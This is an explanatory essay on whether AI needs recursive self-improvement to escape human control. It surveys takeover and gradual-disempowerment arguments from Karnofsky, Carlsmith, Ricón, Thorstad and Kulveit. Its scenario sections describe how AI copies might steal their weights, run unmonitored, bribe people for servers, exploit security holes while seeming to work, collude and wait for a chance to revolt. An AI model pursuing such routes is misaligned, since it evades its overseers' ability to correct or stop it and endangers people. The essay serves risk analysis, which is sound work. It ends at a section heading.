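# Whether AI systems need recursive self-improvement to escape human control

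## What the question is and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs a more capable version of itself, or a successor, which then does the same. Many accounts of AI catastrophe begin with a system improving itself this way until nobody can stop it. People who argue about whether a catastrophe has to begin this way often mean different things by "self-improvement", "control" and "need".

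The reasoning goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by stating that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He defined it as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man" (quoted in Salvaggio (2026), *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who made it, and could therefore design a machine better than itself. The new machine would be a better designer again, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid growth in machine capability that would leave human intelligence far behind.

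Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument doesn't support that certainty. Each machine might improve on the last by a smaller margin, so that progress levels off. Even a brilliant designer also has to wait for chips and test results.

In his next sentence, Good writes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means and why some fear it*). In Good's account, people build this first machine, and ultraintelligent machines design only the later ones. So in the founding text of the intelligence explosion, the control problem arises before any machine has improved itself.

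### From seed AI to the loop that companies run

Good did not explain how a machine would improve its own design. An early and influential proposal was "seed AI", a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, his announcement of one of his first papers on the idea, described a seed AI as a system able to understand and rewrite its own source code. In the popular version, according to the *Seed AI* entry on the forum LessWrong, the program would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level by repeatedly rewriting its code without human help.

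Yudkowsky, who invented the idea of a seed AI, denied in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) that one could bootstrap itself from an unintelligent core. He argued that a weak AI can understand only small pieces of a complicated design such as its own. At first, then, it could only tune small parts of itself, against measures of success that its programmers supplied. Recursive self-improvement proper would come later, once the system had general intelligence and broadly understood how it worked. On this account, people do much of the building and stay involved for some time.

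Most of what a large language model can do today lies in billions of numbers adjusted during training, so a model that rewrote the comparatively short program that runs them would change few of its abilities. Companies instead build a successor. Their staff write training software, plan experiments, prepare data, and train and test a new model. AI systems can help with all of this. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next.

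Companies disagree about whether that counts as recursive self-improvement. Fortune reports that some use the term for any case where AI helps improve models, while others keep it for AI that does the whole job autonomously. Salvaggio, a sceptic, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, which is a fair question because a model that helps train its successor has not changed itself. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, Jackson takes up the related practical problem of how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

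The answer can depend on how recursive self-improvement is defined. If any AI help in development counts, nearly every advanced system from now on will have recursive self-improvement somewhere in its ancestry, and it will be necessary for loss of control only in the trivial sense that electricity is. The more useful question is whether loss of control requires a closed loop, an improvement process that runs from one generation to the next with no human work or decisions. A model would close the loop if it planned, trained and approved its own successor, and that successor then did the same. In September 2026 Scribner reported that recursive self-improvement in this strong sense had not yet occurred.

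People fear the closed loop largely because of its speed. Generation time is the time an improvement loop takes to get from one system to its successor, and human work takes up much of it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told the Associated Press in the article Fortune carried that the process speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people.

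### What it means to lose control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop AI systems without intolerable losses. For example, an AI system might spread across so many computers that people could stop it only by switching off most of the internet.

The most widely cited definition, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is close to this. It applies the term to cases where at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and where getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme for responding to such events on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", because a society can still choose whether to regain control in the first case but not in the second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research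 Priorities* (2026) uses a similar definition and specifies that loss of control may involve one system or many, may happen by accident or by intent, and may also result from people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. Neither definition mentions self-improvement, so anyone who thinks loss of control requires it has to argue for that separately.

People could lose control of AI in two ways. In a takeover, AI systems act to gain power over people. Gradual loss of control happens as people make many separate decisions to hand work and judgment to AI, even if no system tries to take power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws much the same distinction, between "active" and "passive" scenarios, and its chapter on loss of control covers only the active ones. The report describes wide disagreement about active scenarios. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible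 outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Takeover scenarios usually involve a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. In a harmless example from the report, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

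Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control much more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupts the food supply or something else they rely on. Control also comes in degrees, and people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence. The potential for such losses, they write, has existed for a long time. This definition is useful for thinking about how people might lose control, but it makes the present question too easy, because if a badly disrupted service counts as a loss of control, then self-improvement is obviously not needed. The hard question is whether it is needed for losses that people could not reverse without unacceptable sacrifice.

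A human in the loop is someone whose work or approval a process requires before it can continue, such as an engineer who must approve every change an AI system makes to a company's software before it takes effect. A manager who receives a weekly summary of what the AI did may be supervising it in the everyday sense, but is not in the loop if the work continues regardless. Dependence means that people can no longer do a task, or check it, without the machine. For example, a bank depends on an AI tool if it uses the tool to maintain its old payment code and the last programmer who could read that code has retired.

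### Three claims

People who say that AI could escape control without recursive self-improvement may be making any of three claims:

1. AI can become dangerously capable through human work alone.
2. AI can escape human control without improving itself.
3. A person's presence in a process does not by itself amount to control.

These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. If human engineers, with no help from AI, built a system able to defeat the defences of any computer network, that would show that human work alone can produce dangerous capability, but not that the system could escape human control. It might do exactly what its owners told it to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for a takeover: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it against human control, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity.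 Human work can supply the capability without the other two.

The claim about escape does not depend on the claim about human work, either. A company might develop a model with so much help from AI that it was not the product of human work alone, then stop developing it and put it to use. If that model escaped human control with only the abilities it had when training ended, it would have done so without improving itself. This mixed case is probably the more relevant one, given how AI development now works. The arguments that it is possible concern what a capable system could do with copies of itself, access and time.

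The claim about human presence concerns the person, not the machine. Chin and colleagues think control requires, among other things, a working cycle of sensing, decision and intervention. An engineer who must approve every software change is in the loop by definition, but she may keep approving changes when part of this cycle has failed. If she cannot tell what a change does, the sensing has failed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, can distort her decision. If her employer would replace her for refusing, she may have no real power to intervene.

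An improvement loop that requires a human signature is by definition not closed, but the signature may not be enough to keep people in control of what the loop produces.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely dangerous

Most disputes in this area turn on what kind of condition self-improvement is supposed to be. It is a necessary condition of losing control if control cannot be lost without it, and a single possible case of loss without it would refute that. It is a sufficient condition if loss of control always follows from it. And it is a contributing factor if it raises the odds. Writing *L* for loss of control and *R* for a closed loop, the three positions look like this:

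- necessary: P(*L* given no *R*) = 0
- sufficient: P(*L* given *R*) = 1
- contributing: P(*L* given *R*) is greater than P(*L* given no *R*)

(Strictly, a probability of zero is a little weaker than impossibility, but nothing here depends on the difference.)

An imaginary forecaster gives even odds that some company will achieve recursive self-improvement by 2040. She puts the chance of losing control at 30% if one does and 4% if none does, so her overall estimate is 17% (half of 30% plus half of 4%). She thinks self-improvement is neither necessary for losing control, since she sees a 4% chance without it, nor sufficient, since she sees only a 30% chance with it. Yet 15 of her 17 percentage points come from futures with self-improvement, so she could consistently call it the most likely route to disaster and campaign against it. If a ban on it succeeded and changed nothing else, her estimate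 would fall from 17% to 4%, a large reduction that still leaves a substantial risk.

Much of the published discussion, read carefully, takes the contributing view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not list self-improvement among its three requirements, but says that progress in automating AI research can accelerate loss-of-control scenarios. Scribner writes that crossing the threshold is not dangerous in itself, and that the fear is of crossing it without human control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, ties the risk to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. Those conditions apply equally to a model that people built themselves.

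The question has become practical in 2026 because companies report that AI does much of their AI development, while public debate treats fully closing that loop, known as full recursive self-improvement (RSI), as the line that nobody should cross. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The announcement, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), called this "a first small step towards a speed limit to prevent full RSI". Häggström calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. The two men disagree about how much to slow down before reaching full RSI, but a system might be able to escape human control before that point, without improving itself.

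## Arguments that takeover does not need self-improvement

A takeover requires capability, propensity and opportunity, and none of these depends on who built the system. Since 2015, several writers have argued that a system people built, with or without AI help, could take over before it had improved itself. Some imagine a single system that finds something no person has thought of. Others argue that a very large number of systems would be enough if each were about as able as a skilled office worker.

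### Takeover before self-improvement

In the mid-2010s sceptics often dismissed AI risk on the ground that an intelligence explosion sounded like science fiction. The machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, thought an explosion fairly likely herself. But she expected general AI, meaning AI able to do most of what people can, to threaten human survival even if an explosion were impossible. Her reasons come down to four premises:

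1. Researchers, companies and governments gain from building the most powerful AI they can as fast as they can, and human intelligence is probably not the ceiling.
2. More resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so advanced systems will by default pursue both.
3. People do not know how to write down everything they value for a machine, and a machine that understood human values perfectly might still not adopt them.
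4. A general AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers, after which people might be unable to shut it down.

If she is right, people may build a system that works against them and that they cannot stop. Krakovna cites an experiment to show how a machine can satisfy its instructions in an unwanted way. A program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and it instead designed a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers.

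None of these premises involves self-improvement. The argument depends most on the claim that advanced systems will seek resources and resist shutdown, which critics have attacked hardest.

Krakovna leaves open whether the intelligence explosion or the takeover would come first. In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, AlexMennen (2017) argues that the order depends on which skills come easily to machines. An explosion can begin once AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, while a takeover becomes possible once AI is sufficiently better than humanity as a whole at achieving its goals in the world. AI could not do AI research well in 2017, so AlexMennen thought the task might prove unusually hard for it. In that case, an AI could find a weakness in human defences, or excel at some other kind of engineering, while it was still a mediocre AI researcher.

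That reason looks weaker in 2026, when companies report that AI does much of their AI development. But it is still unclear whether self-improvement would come before the ability to take over, because the programming skill that makes a system useful for building AI also helps it find flaws in other people's software.

AlexMennen adds that a system able to build a better successor might choose not to, because it might be unable to make the successor share its goals. In their survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report a similar argument from the legal scholar Peter Salib. A system that avoids building a successor for this reason could still make unmodified copies of itself, since a copy starts with the same goals. But AlexMennen concedes that an AI attempting takeover without an intelligence explosion would have a smaller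 advantage over people, so it would be more likely to fail and people would have a better chance of containing it.

Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, give another reason why takeover might come before self-improvement. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that people may reach general AI by brute force, without understanding intelligence, and that the resulting mind may be too messy for even the AI to understand. Such a system might still be able to do other kinds of science. They conclude that it could work out nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it could work out how to improve itself.

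This reasoning applies better to seed AI, which rewrites its own code, than to the way companies now build successors. Companies train new models without understanding the old ones, and a capable AI could presumably do the same. A messy mind would therefore make it hard for an AI to edit itself but would do little to stop it from training a replacement. Soares and Bensinger still see a decent chance that self-improvement plays an important early part.

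Soares and Bensinger wrote the post in 2022, mainly to defend the record of their institute, MIRI. Critics, some of them at OpenAI, had asked why MIRI spent so many years on recursive self-improvement. Soares and Bensinger answer that around 2008 most people who discussed advanced AI thought it would not rise far above human ability, or would leave economic growth much as before. They say recursive self-improvement was an argument against those people, meant to show that a smart enough AI would leave humans far behind. They say it was not mainly a forecast that AI would arrive as a seed AI, although they grant that this was Yudkowsky's top guess at the time.

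A commenter under the post called this history misleading. The commenter wrote that MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, had intended to build a seed AI itself, and that Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions" in a 2011 debate. A book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) introduces Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on "Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement". The commenter seems right that recursive self-improvement was central to the institute's plans. Soares and Bensinger could still be right about why its staff argued for it so much in public, since the staff could easily have had both motives.

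Yudkowsky and Soares have since written a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an AI called Sable destroys humanity. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts how Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), runs a copy that nobody monitors and starts a pandemic, and only then improves itself into a superintelligence. So even in a story co-written by Yudkowsky, who came up with the idea of seed AI, people lose control of the system first, and self-improvement then completes the takeover.

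### Winning by numbers

These scenarios turn on one system outdoing people at something. Holden Karnofsky described a route that needs no such brilliance in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog. He reasons as follows:

1. Someone builds an AI that can do roughly anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.
2. Training the system takes vastly more computation than running it, so its makers can immediately run an enormous number of copies.
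3. The copies coordinate to overthrow humanity.
4. That many copies could find money, servers and human helpers that people could not easily cut off.

Karnofsky assumes that copies of an AI system coordinate against humanity, because he wants to know what would happen if they did. He argues that the copies could then defeat humanity even if none was much more capable than a skilled person.

The size of the population comes from a short calculation. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so:

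copies running for a year = training computation ÷ (computation per second per copy × 3.15 × 10⁷)

Karnofsky estimates in a footnote that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 3.15 × 10²¹ per year. The computation used for training could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year, which he rounds to 300 million. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

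He took the inputs from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but chose them himself from within its ranges. His running cost is a tenth of her central estimate. His training figure is ten times the computation that she centrally expected to be available in 2036, the year in which he sets the scenario. The result moves a long way with these choices:

| Operations to train | Operations per second per copy | Copies running for a year |
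|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 |
| 10³² | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 billion |

Only the ratio of the two inputs matters. Karnofsky says that Cotra's central assumptions taken together would give him a larger number of copies, because they imply that training takes much more compute and happens later. But if somebody finds a way to train human-level AI with little compute, the hardware left over from training will run far fewer copies, and the argument from numbers becomes much weaker.

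The formula also counts years of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same machines could run 317 million copies. If it took six months, they could run about 634 million, because they would do the same amount of computation in half the time.

José Luis Ricón, in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), objects that Karnofsky counts operations and ignores memory. He applies the method to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He estimates from operations alone that the 1,024 processors that reportedly trained it could run 125,000 copies, each producing about a word per second, though his own inputs give nearer 85,000. But GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes of memory and each processor had 32, so only about 90 copies would fit. Ricón allows for a further 100-fold improvement from future efficiency, which would raise the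 total to about 9,000 copies.

The objection is sound but goes too far. Companies that run language models usually load one set of weights and use it for many conversations at once, each of which takes some extra memory. The figure of 90 is therefore a count of loaded models, and the number of agents at work could be many times higher. That number would probably still be well below the estimate based on counting operations.

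The largest teams of AI agents so far are much smaller than Karnofsky's 300 million. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents worked together on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Karnofsky's number is about 30,000 times larger, although OpenAI could presumably have run more agents. The project supports his assumption that large numbers of AI agents can cooperate on something very hard. But OpenAI had set them the task, so the project is weak evidence about whether they would cooperate against the company.

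One part of Karnofsky's scenario comes close to self-improvement. He expects the copies to research more efficient computing, which would let the same hardware run more copies, and those could do more research. This loop increases the number of copies without necessarily making any of them more capable. The first few hundred million copies do not depend on it, though the later growth to billions might.

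### Hardware that people own

Every copy needs a computer, and the computer's owner could switch it off. At the 2021 price of roughly a dollar per 10¹⁷ operations, running each of Karnofsky's copies would also cost about $31,500 a year, and running all 317 million would cost about $10 trillion. Prices fall, but the bill would still be very large, and whoever paid it would want to know what the copies were being used for.

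Karnofsky agrees that the off switch would hinder the copies, but suggests several ways around it. They could bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them, so that on paper the property had a human owner. They could also exploit security holes in the company's own machines and use them for something else while appearing to work. In any case, he expects people to put copies throughout the economy themselves, because it is profitable. Rebellious copies would then behave well and wait, much as a population can stay quiet until a revolution has a chance of succeeding.

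He thinks a world that kept AI scarce would be vulnerable in a different way, because a single escaped system could use the large amount of idle or rentable computing power to copy itself.

Ricón thinks escape is harder than this. A model of several hundred gigabytes will not fit on an ordinary personal computer, and spreading it over many of them would make it very slow. It could usefully copy itself only to large data centres, most of which belong to a few companies with fairly good security. Carl Shulman, one of his reviewers, replied that running a model across many machines is more feasible than Ricón supposed, and that an AI could seize part of a data centre without the owners noticing. Ricón accepted the point about data centres and took it as a reason to protect them above everything else.

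How well that would work depends on how good AI becomes at breaking into computer systems. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported strong network-attack ability in OpenAI's latest models, which people developed with AI help but without a closed loop of self-improvement. This makes Karnofsky's assumption about security holes more plausible than it was in 2022, although defenders can use the same models to find and fix them.

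### How much ability is enough

Ricón does not think the number of copies matters much, because one system could be dangerous enough. In his essay, he tries to make the case for AI risk without the parts that many readers find hard to believe. He assumes no advanced nanotechnology, no persuasion beyond what the best human con artist could manage, and no recursive self-improvement. The system may improve itself somewhat, but it starts out close to the best that anyone can build.

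Ricón then assumes the worst about everything else: general AI exists, safety work has failed, and someone has given the system the goal of making Earth uninhabitable. Its advantages are speed, a perfect memory and an ability to make plans too complicated for people. He compares it to a version of Google whose employees can read each other's minds, never forget anything and think 100 times faster than normal. He concludes that these advantages would be enough to threaten humanity, given sufficient time.

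In one of Ricón's scenarios, the system sets up a company under a stolen identity, poses as a reclusive founder, and hires an assistant to attend meetings in person. The company builds robots, which eventually run the factory. A human fraudster could take most of these steps today. But Ricón doubts that anyone can engineer good robots without trial and error and on-site experts, and without nanotechnology the system needs either robots or cooperative people. All this takes time, during which employees and suppliers may notice something odd. He therefore recommends making society harder to attack, as well as making AI safer.

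Ricón assumes an extremely capable system, so he does not have to explain how people would build one without much help from AI. His argument supports the claim that AI could escape control without improving itself, but not the separate claim that human work alone could make AI dangerous.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) doubts that being cleverer than a person would give an AI system much power. Grace argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day fetching water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann to invent a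 better weapon than a whole society can.

This is a serious problem for the lone inventor that AlexMennen, Soares and Bensinger have in mind. It weakens Karnofsky's argument much less, because hundreds of millions of skilled workers are something like a society. Grace similarly says that whether AI can take over depends partly on how much thinking it does in total, which the usual arguments don't estimate. She also points out that people will have AI tools of their own, so AI would face people with good software.

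Access to resources is another difficulty. AI systems today do not own property or receive wages, and their owners keep the money if their work sells. Grace infers that AI systems may accumulate power slowly or not at all, even when they are very good at their jobs. Karnofsky could answer that the AI copies in his scenario would steal, or work through human allies. That is possible, but stealing or working through allies would give people more chances to catch them than getting rich openly would.

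### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith gives the fullest version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true. The systems he describes outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what power over people would let them do.

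| Premise | Does it need self-improvement? |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | No. People could build them, with or without AI help |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | No |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that sometimes would but still look worth using | No |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing damage of, say, more than $1 trillion | No |
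| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | No, but rapid self-improvement makes it likelier |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | No. This is a judgment of value |

Carlsmith says that serious risk can arise without recursive self-improvement or any other rapid rise in capability. In 2021 he put the chance that all six premises of his argument are true at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable. The total is the product of six probabilities, and ruling out self-improvement would lower it mostly by making permanent loss of power less likely. Halving that probability would halve the total. The total would reach zero only if people were certain to regain control whenever AI improved slowly.

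Carlsmith expects people to catch many early attempts to escape control, since weak systems misbehave clumsily, but he does not think they are certain to prevent a takeover. A frightening incident could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries. But more capable systems will be better at judging when they would get caught, and training a system not to lie may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. People can also know about a danger for decades without dealing with it, as they have with climate change. In his account, self-improvement raises the risk mainly because rapid progress would leave people less time to notice problems and respond.

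Rival companies and states might also keep one another's AI systems in check, in which case no single system could dominate, because all the others would resist it. AlexMennen agrees that takeover without an intelligence explosion would probably be slow enough for several AIs to become powerful at once. Carlsmith replies that people who lose control are no better off for losing it to several AIs rather than one. Chimpanzees, for example, have no say in how the world is run, even though no single human rules it. If nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power for themselves, and they drove most scientific and economic growth, people would be in a weak position even if the systems also competed with each other.

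Karnofsky gives a similar answer, but both men describe a world where most AI systems have already turned against people. The objection is strongest when only some have. Kraus points out that billions of other capable AI agents, as well as billions of people, could have reasons to oppose a superintelligence by the time one exists. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could collude. Kraus answers that preventing widespread collusion may not require aligning them perfectly.

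Whether many AI systems would fail together depends largely on how varied they are. A thousand products built on one company's model might all share a flaw. Systems that different developers trained in different ways would be less likely to fail together, though they could if every developer used the same inadequate methods.

### Whether AI would seek power at all

Krakovna's and Carlsmith's arguments both depend on AI systems wanting power, or at least acting as if they did. The usual reason for expecting this is that power helps with nearly any goal. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) separates three claims that writers tend to run together: that power may be useful for many goals, that intelligent systems may therefore pursue it to some extent, and that they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad writes that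 money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would tend to seek power. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, defines the power of a situation *s* roughly as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

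Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*\* is the value of the best course of action from *s* onward. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, and E is the average over possible rewards. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards, situations with more options have at least as much power as those with fewer, and that keeping options open tends to be best.

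Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states: shut down, A or B. It can reach A and B only by staying on. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues took results like this to suggest that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

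Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with ten harmless ones, in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never return. There are now twelve possible endings, and if each is equally likely to have the highest reward, the agent does best by counting sheep in ten cases out of twelve. A sophisticated agent might see that the ten states are really all the same, but then counting states does not predict what it will do, and the original result is little evidence about shutdown either. Alternatively, the agent might go and count sheep, in which case developers have an easy way to make it harmless.

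He also objects more broadly that these theorems leave out the developers, who don't choose an AI's goals at random from all possible goals. There are many more ways to mistreat an old lady than to help her across the road, but that doesn't give us reason to expect a decent person to mistreat her. An AI clever enough to overpower humanity would probably also understand why people object to being overpowered, and anyone who thinks it would not care has to argue for that.

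This is a strong case against relying on the theorems, including an early one from MIRI that seems to be the formal result Krakovna cites. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who does not rely on them, and Thorstad leaves open whether such informal arguments succeed. Defenders of the informal arguments point to systems that learned something other than what their developers wanted, such as the agent that kept going to the coin's old spot. Bales and colleagues describe another, which steered in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game and never finished the race. In both cases, developers chose the goals and still got them wrong. But neither system sought power over anyone, so the examples are much stronger evidence for misalignment than for takeover.

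Grace gives another reason to doubt the motive. Many useful systems may behave as if they had a goal in familiar situations without looking for new and extreme ways to achieve it. An AI that tries to make a supermarket profitable might plan and forecast well but never consider seizing the power grid, because its training did not produce that sort of behaviour. Goals can also be short-term, like those of a chess player who cares only about winning the current timed game and so has no use for a ten-year plan.

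Taking over the world is usually a terrible plan, even for a determined agent with a long-term goal. Grace, for example, would like a good romance, and ruling the universe would presumably help, but it would take so much effort that the idea isn't worth considering. Takeover might be much easier for an AI than for her, but it would have to be vastly easier before it was the best way to achieve a goal such as increasing a company's market share.

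Most doubts about motive apply equally to a system that has improved itself, so they don't show that self-improvement is necessary. This doubt is different because the difficulty and risk of a takeover depend on the system's ability. A vastly superhuman system might take over easily, while one only slightly ahead of people would face a long and risky fight and have more reason to settle for what it could get peacefully. Ruling out self-improvement could therefore make AI less likely to attempt a takeover as well as less likely to succeed. How much less is unknown, since nobody has measured how difficult or risky a takeover would be for an AI of any given ability. Grace herself concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she sees no way for the arguments to establish it with near-certainty.

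## Arguments that control can be lost while people stay in the loop

Grace's doubts about whether AI would attempt a takeover matter less if people could lose control without one. Several writers think competition could push companies and governments to hand over one decision after another, until they would lose too much by taking them back. Others describe an AI that seeks power but needs people's labour or approval, and so has good reason to keep them at work. In both cases, people would still be working and signing documents after losing the ability to change course.

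### Losing control when no AI seeks power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. It argues that a less visible reason matters more, which is that these institutions cannot run without people. Payment for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. A government that wants tax revenue needs productive citizens, and one that wants an army needs soldiers, who can refuse orders.

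If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people. People will also be less able to steer institutions deliberately, because strikers have no leverage over a firm that can run without them, and people without wages have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues' closest existing example is the rentier state, whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It needs little tax from its citizens, so it can ignore them, and it can pay to keep the elite and the army loyal. Oil money does not have to corrupt institutions that are already strong, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police and run most of its economy, and an AI-run state might not need people for either.

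These scenarios require AI that outperforms people in almost every role, but it doesn't have to plan anything or improve itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That is a large assumption. If progress stopped once AI could do half of all office work, institutions would still need people for the rest. But human developers could supply the progress, so the argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

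Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe much the same process in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. They say that loss of control can emerge "structurally", as society hands decisions to automated systems that it can no longer do without. It can also happen because somebody deliberately releases a dangerous AI, or because fully automated AI research outruns its safeguards. Only automated research involves a closed loop, but they are most pessimistic about that case. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start such a loop at full speed.

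### How a firm hands over its decisions

An imaginary lender shows how the structural process could work. Its 20 loan officers together assess 600 applications a day and have 16 minutes for each. The lender then buys an AI system that recommends a decision on every application, and an officer must approve each decision.

| Stage | Applications a day | Loan officers | Time for each application |
|---|---|---|---|
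| Before AI | 600 | 20 | 16 minutes |
| AI recommends, officers approve | 2,400 | 20 | 4 minutes |
| Rivals have cut staff and prices | 6,000 | 10 | 48 seconds |

At first the lender grows because the AI makes loans cheaper to process. Its rivals then buy similar systems and cut their staff and prices. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to lose business to firms without it, so the lender cuts its staff as well instead of insisting on 16 minutes for every application.

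Human skill declines next. A young banker has little reason to spend years learning to judge loans if the job seems likely to disappear, and the lender has little reason to train her. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it can begin before the AI is able to do the whole job. The officers who could assess an application unaided retire, and their replacements read a second AI's summary of the first AI's reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of dependence self-reinforcing, because once machines set the pace, people need more machines to keep up.

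Now suppose the officers suspect that the AI is approving bad loans. They can still reject any application, but 48 seconds is too short to tell which ones they should reject. To give all 6,000 applications the original 16 minutes, the lender would need 200 trained officers. It has ten people who have never done the job unaided, and its rivals would take its customers while it trained more. A person still approves every loan, as the rules require, and no AI has deceived or resisted anyone, but the firm can't change how it makes its decisions without losing business.

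If only one lender is in this position, people have not fully lost control, because its customers can go elsewhere and a regulator can close it. The outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear requires most firms to be in this position at once, under governments that cannot or will not correct them. A rule that applied to every lender would remove the disadvantage of being careful. Automation handles most of a flight, but airliners still fly with two pilots, partly because regulators do not let any airline save money by dropping one.

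Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. Companies can spend their AI profits on lobbying, and a country that limits AI may fall behind countries that don't. Some remedies also shift the problem from one part of society to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but their income comes from a government that no longer depends on them.

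These pressures are real, but they don't make a permanent loss of control certain. Safeguards would have to fail in most of the powerful countries, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely that is. They do give a good reason why people might react late. In what they call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while making a shrinking share of the decisions, so the usual economic statistics look healthy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. That would be much easier to notice, but by then people might have few means left to reverse it.

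### Why a power-seeking AI might keep people at work

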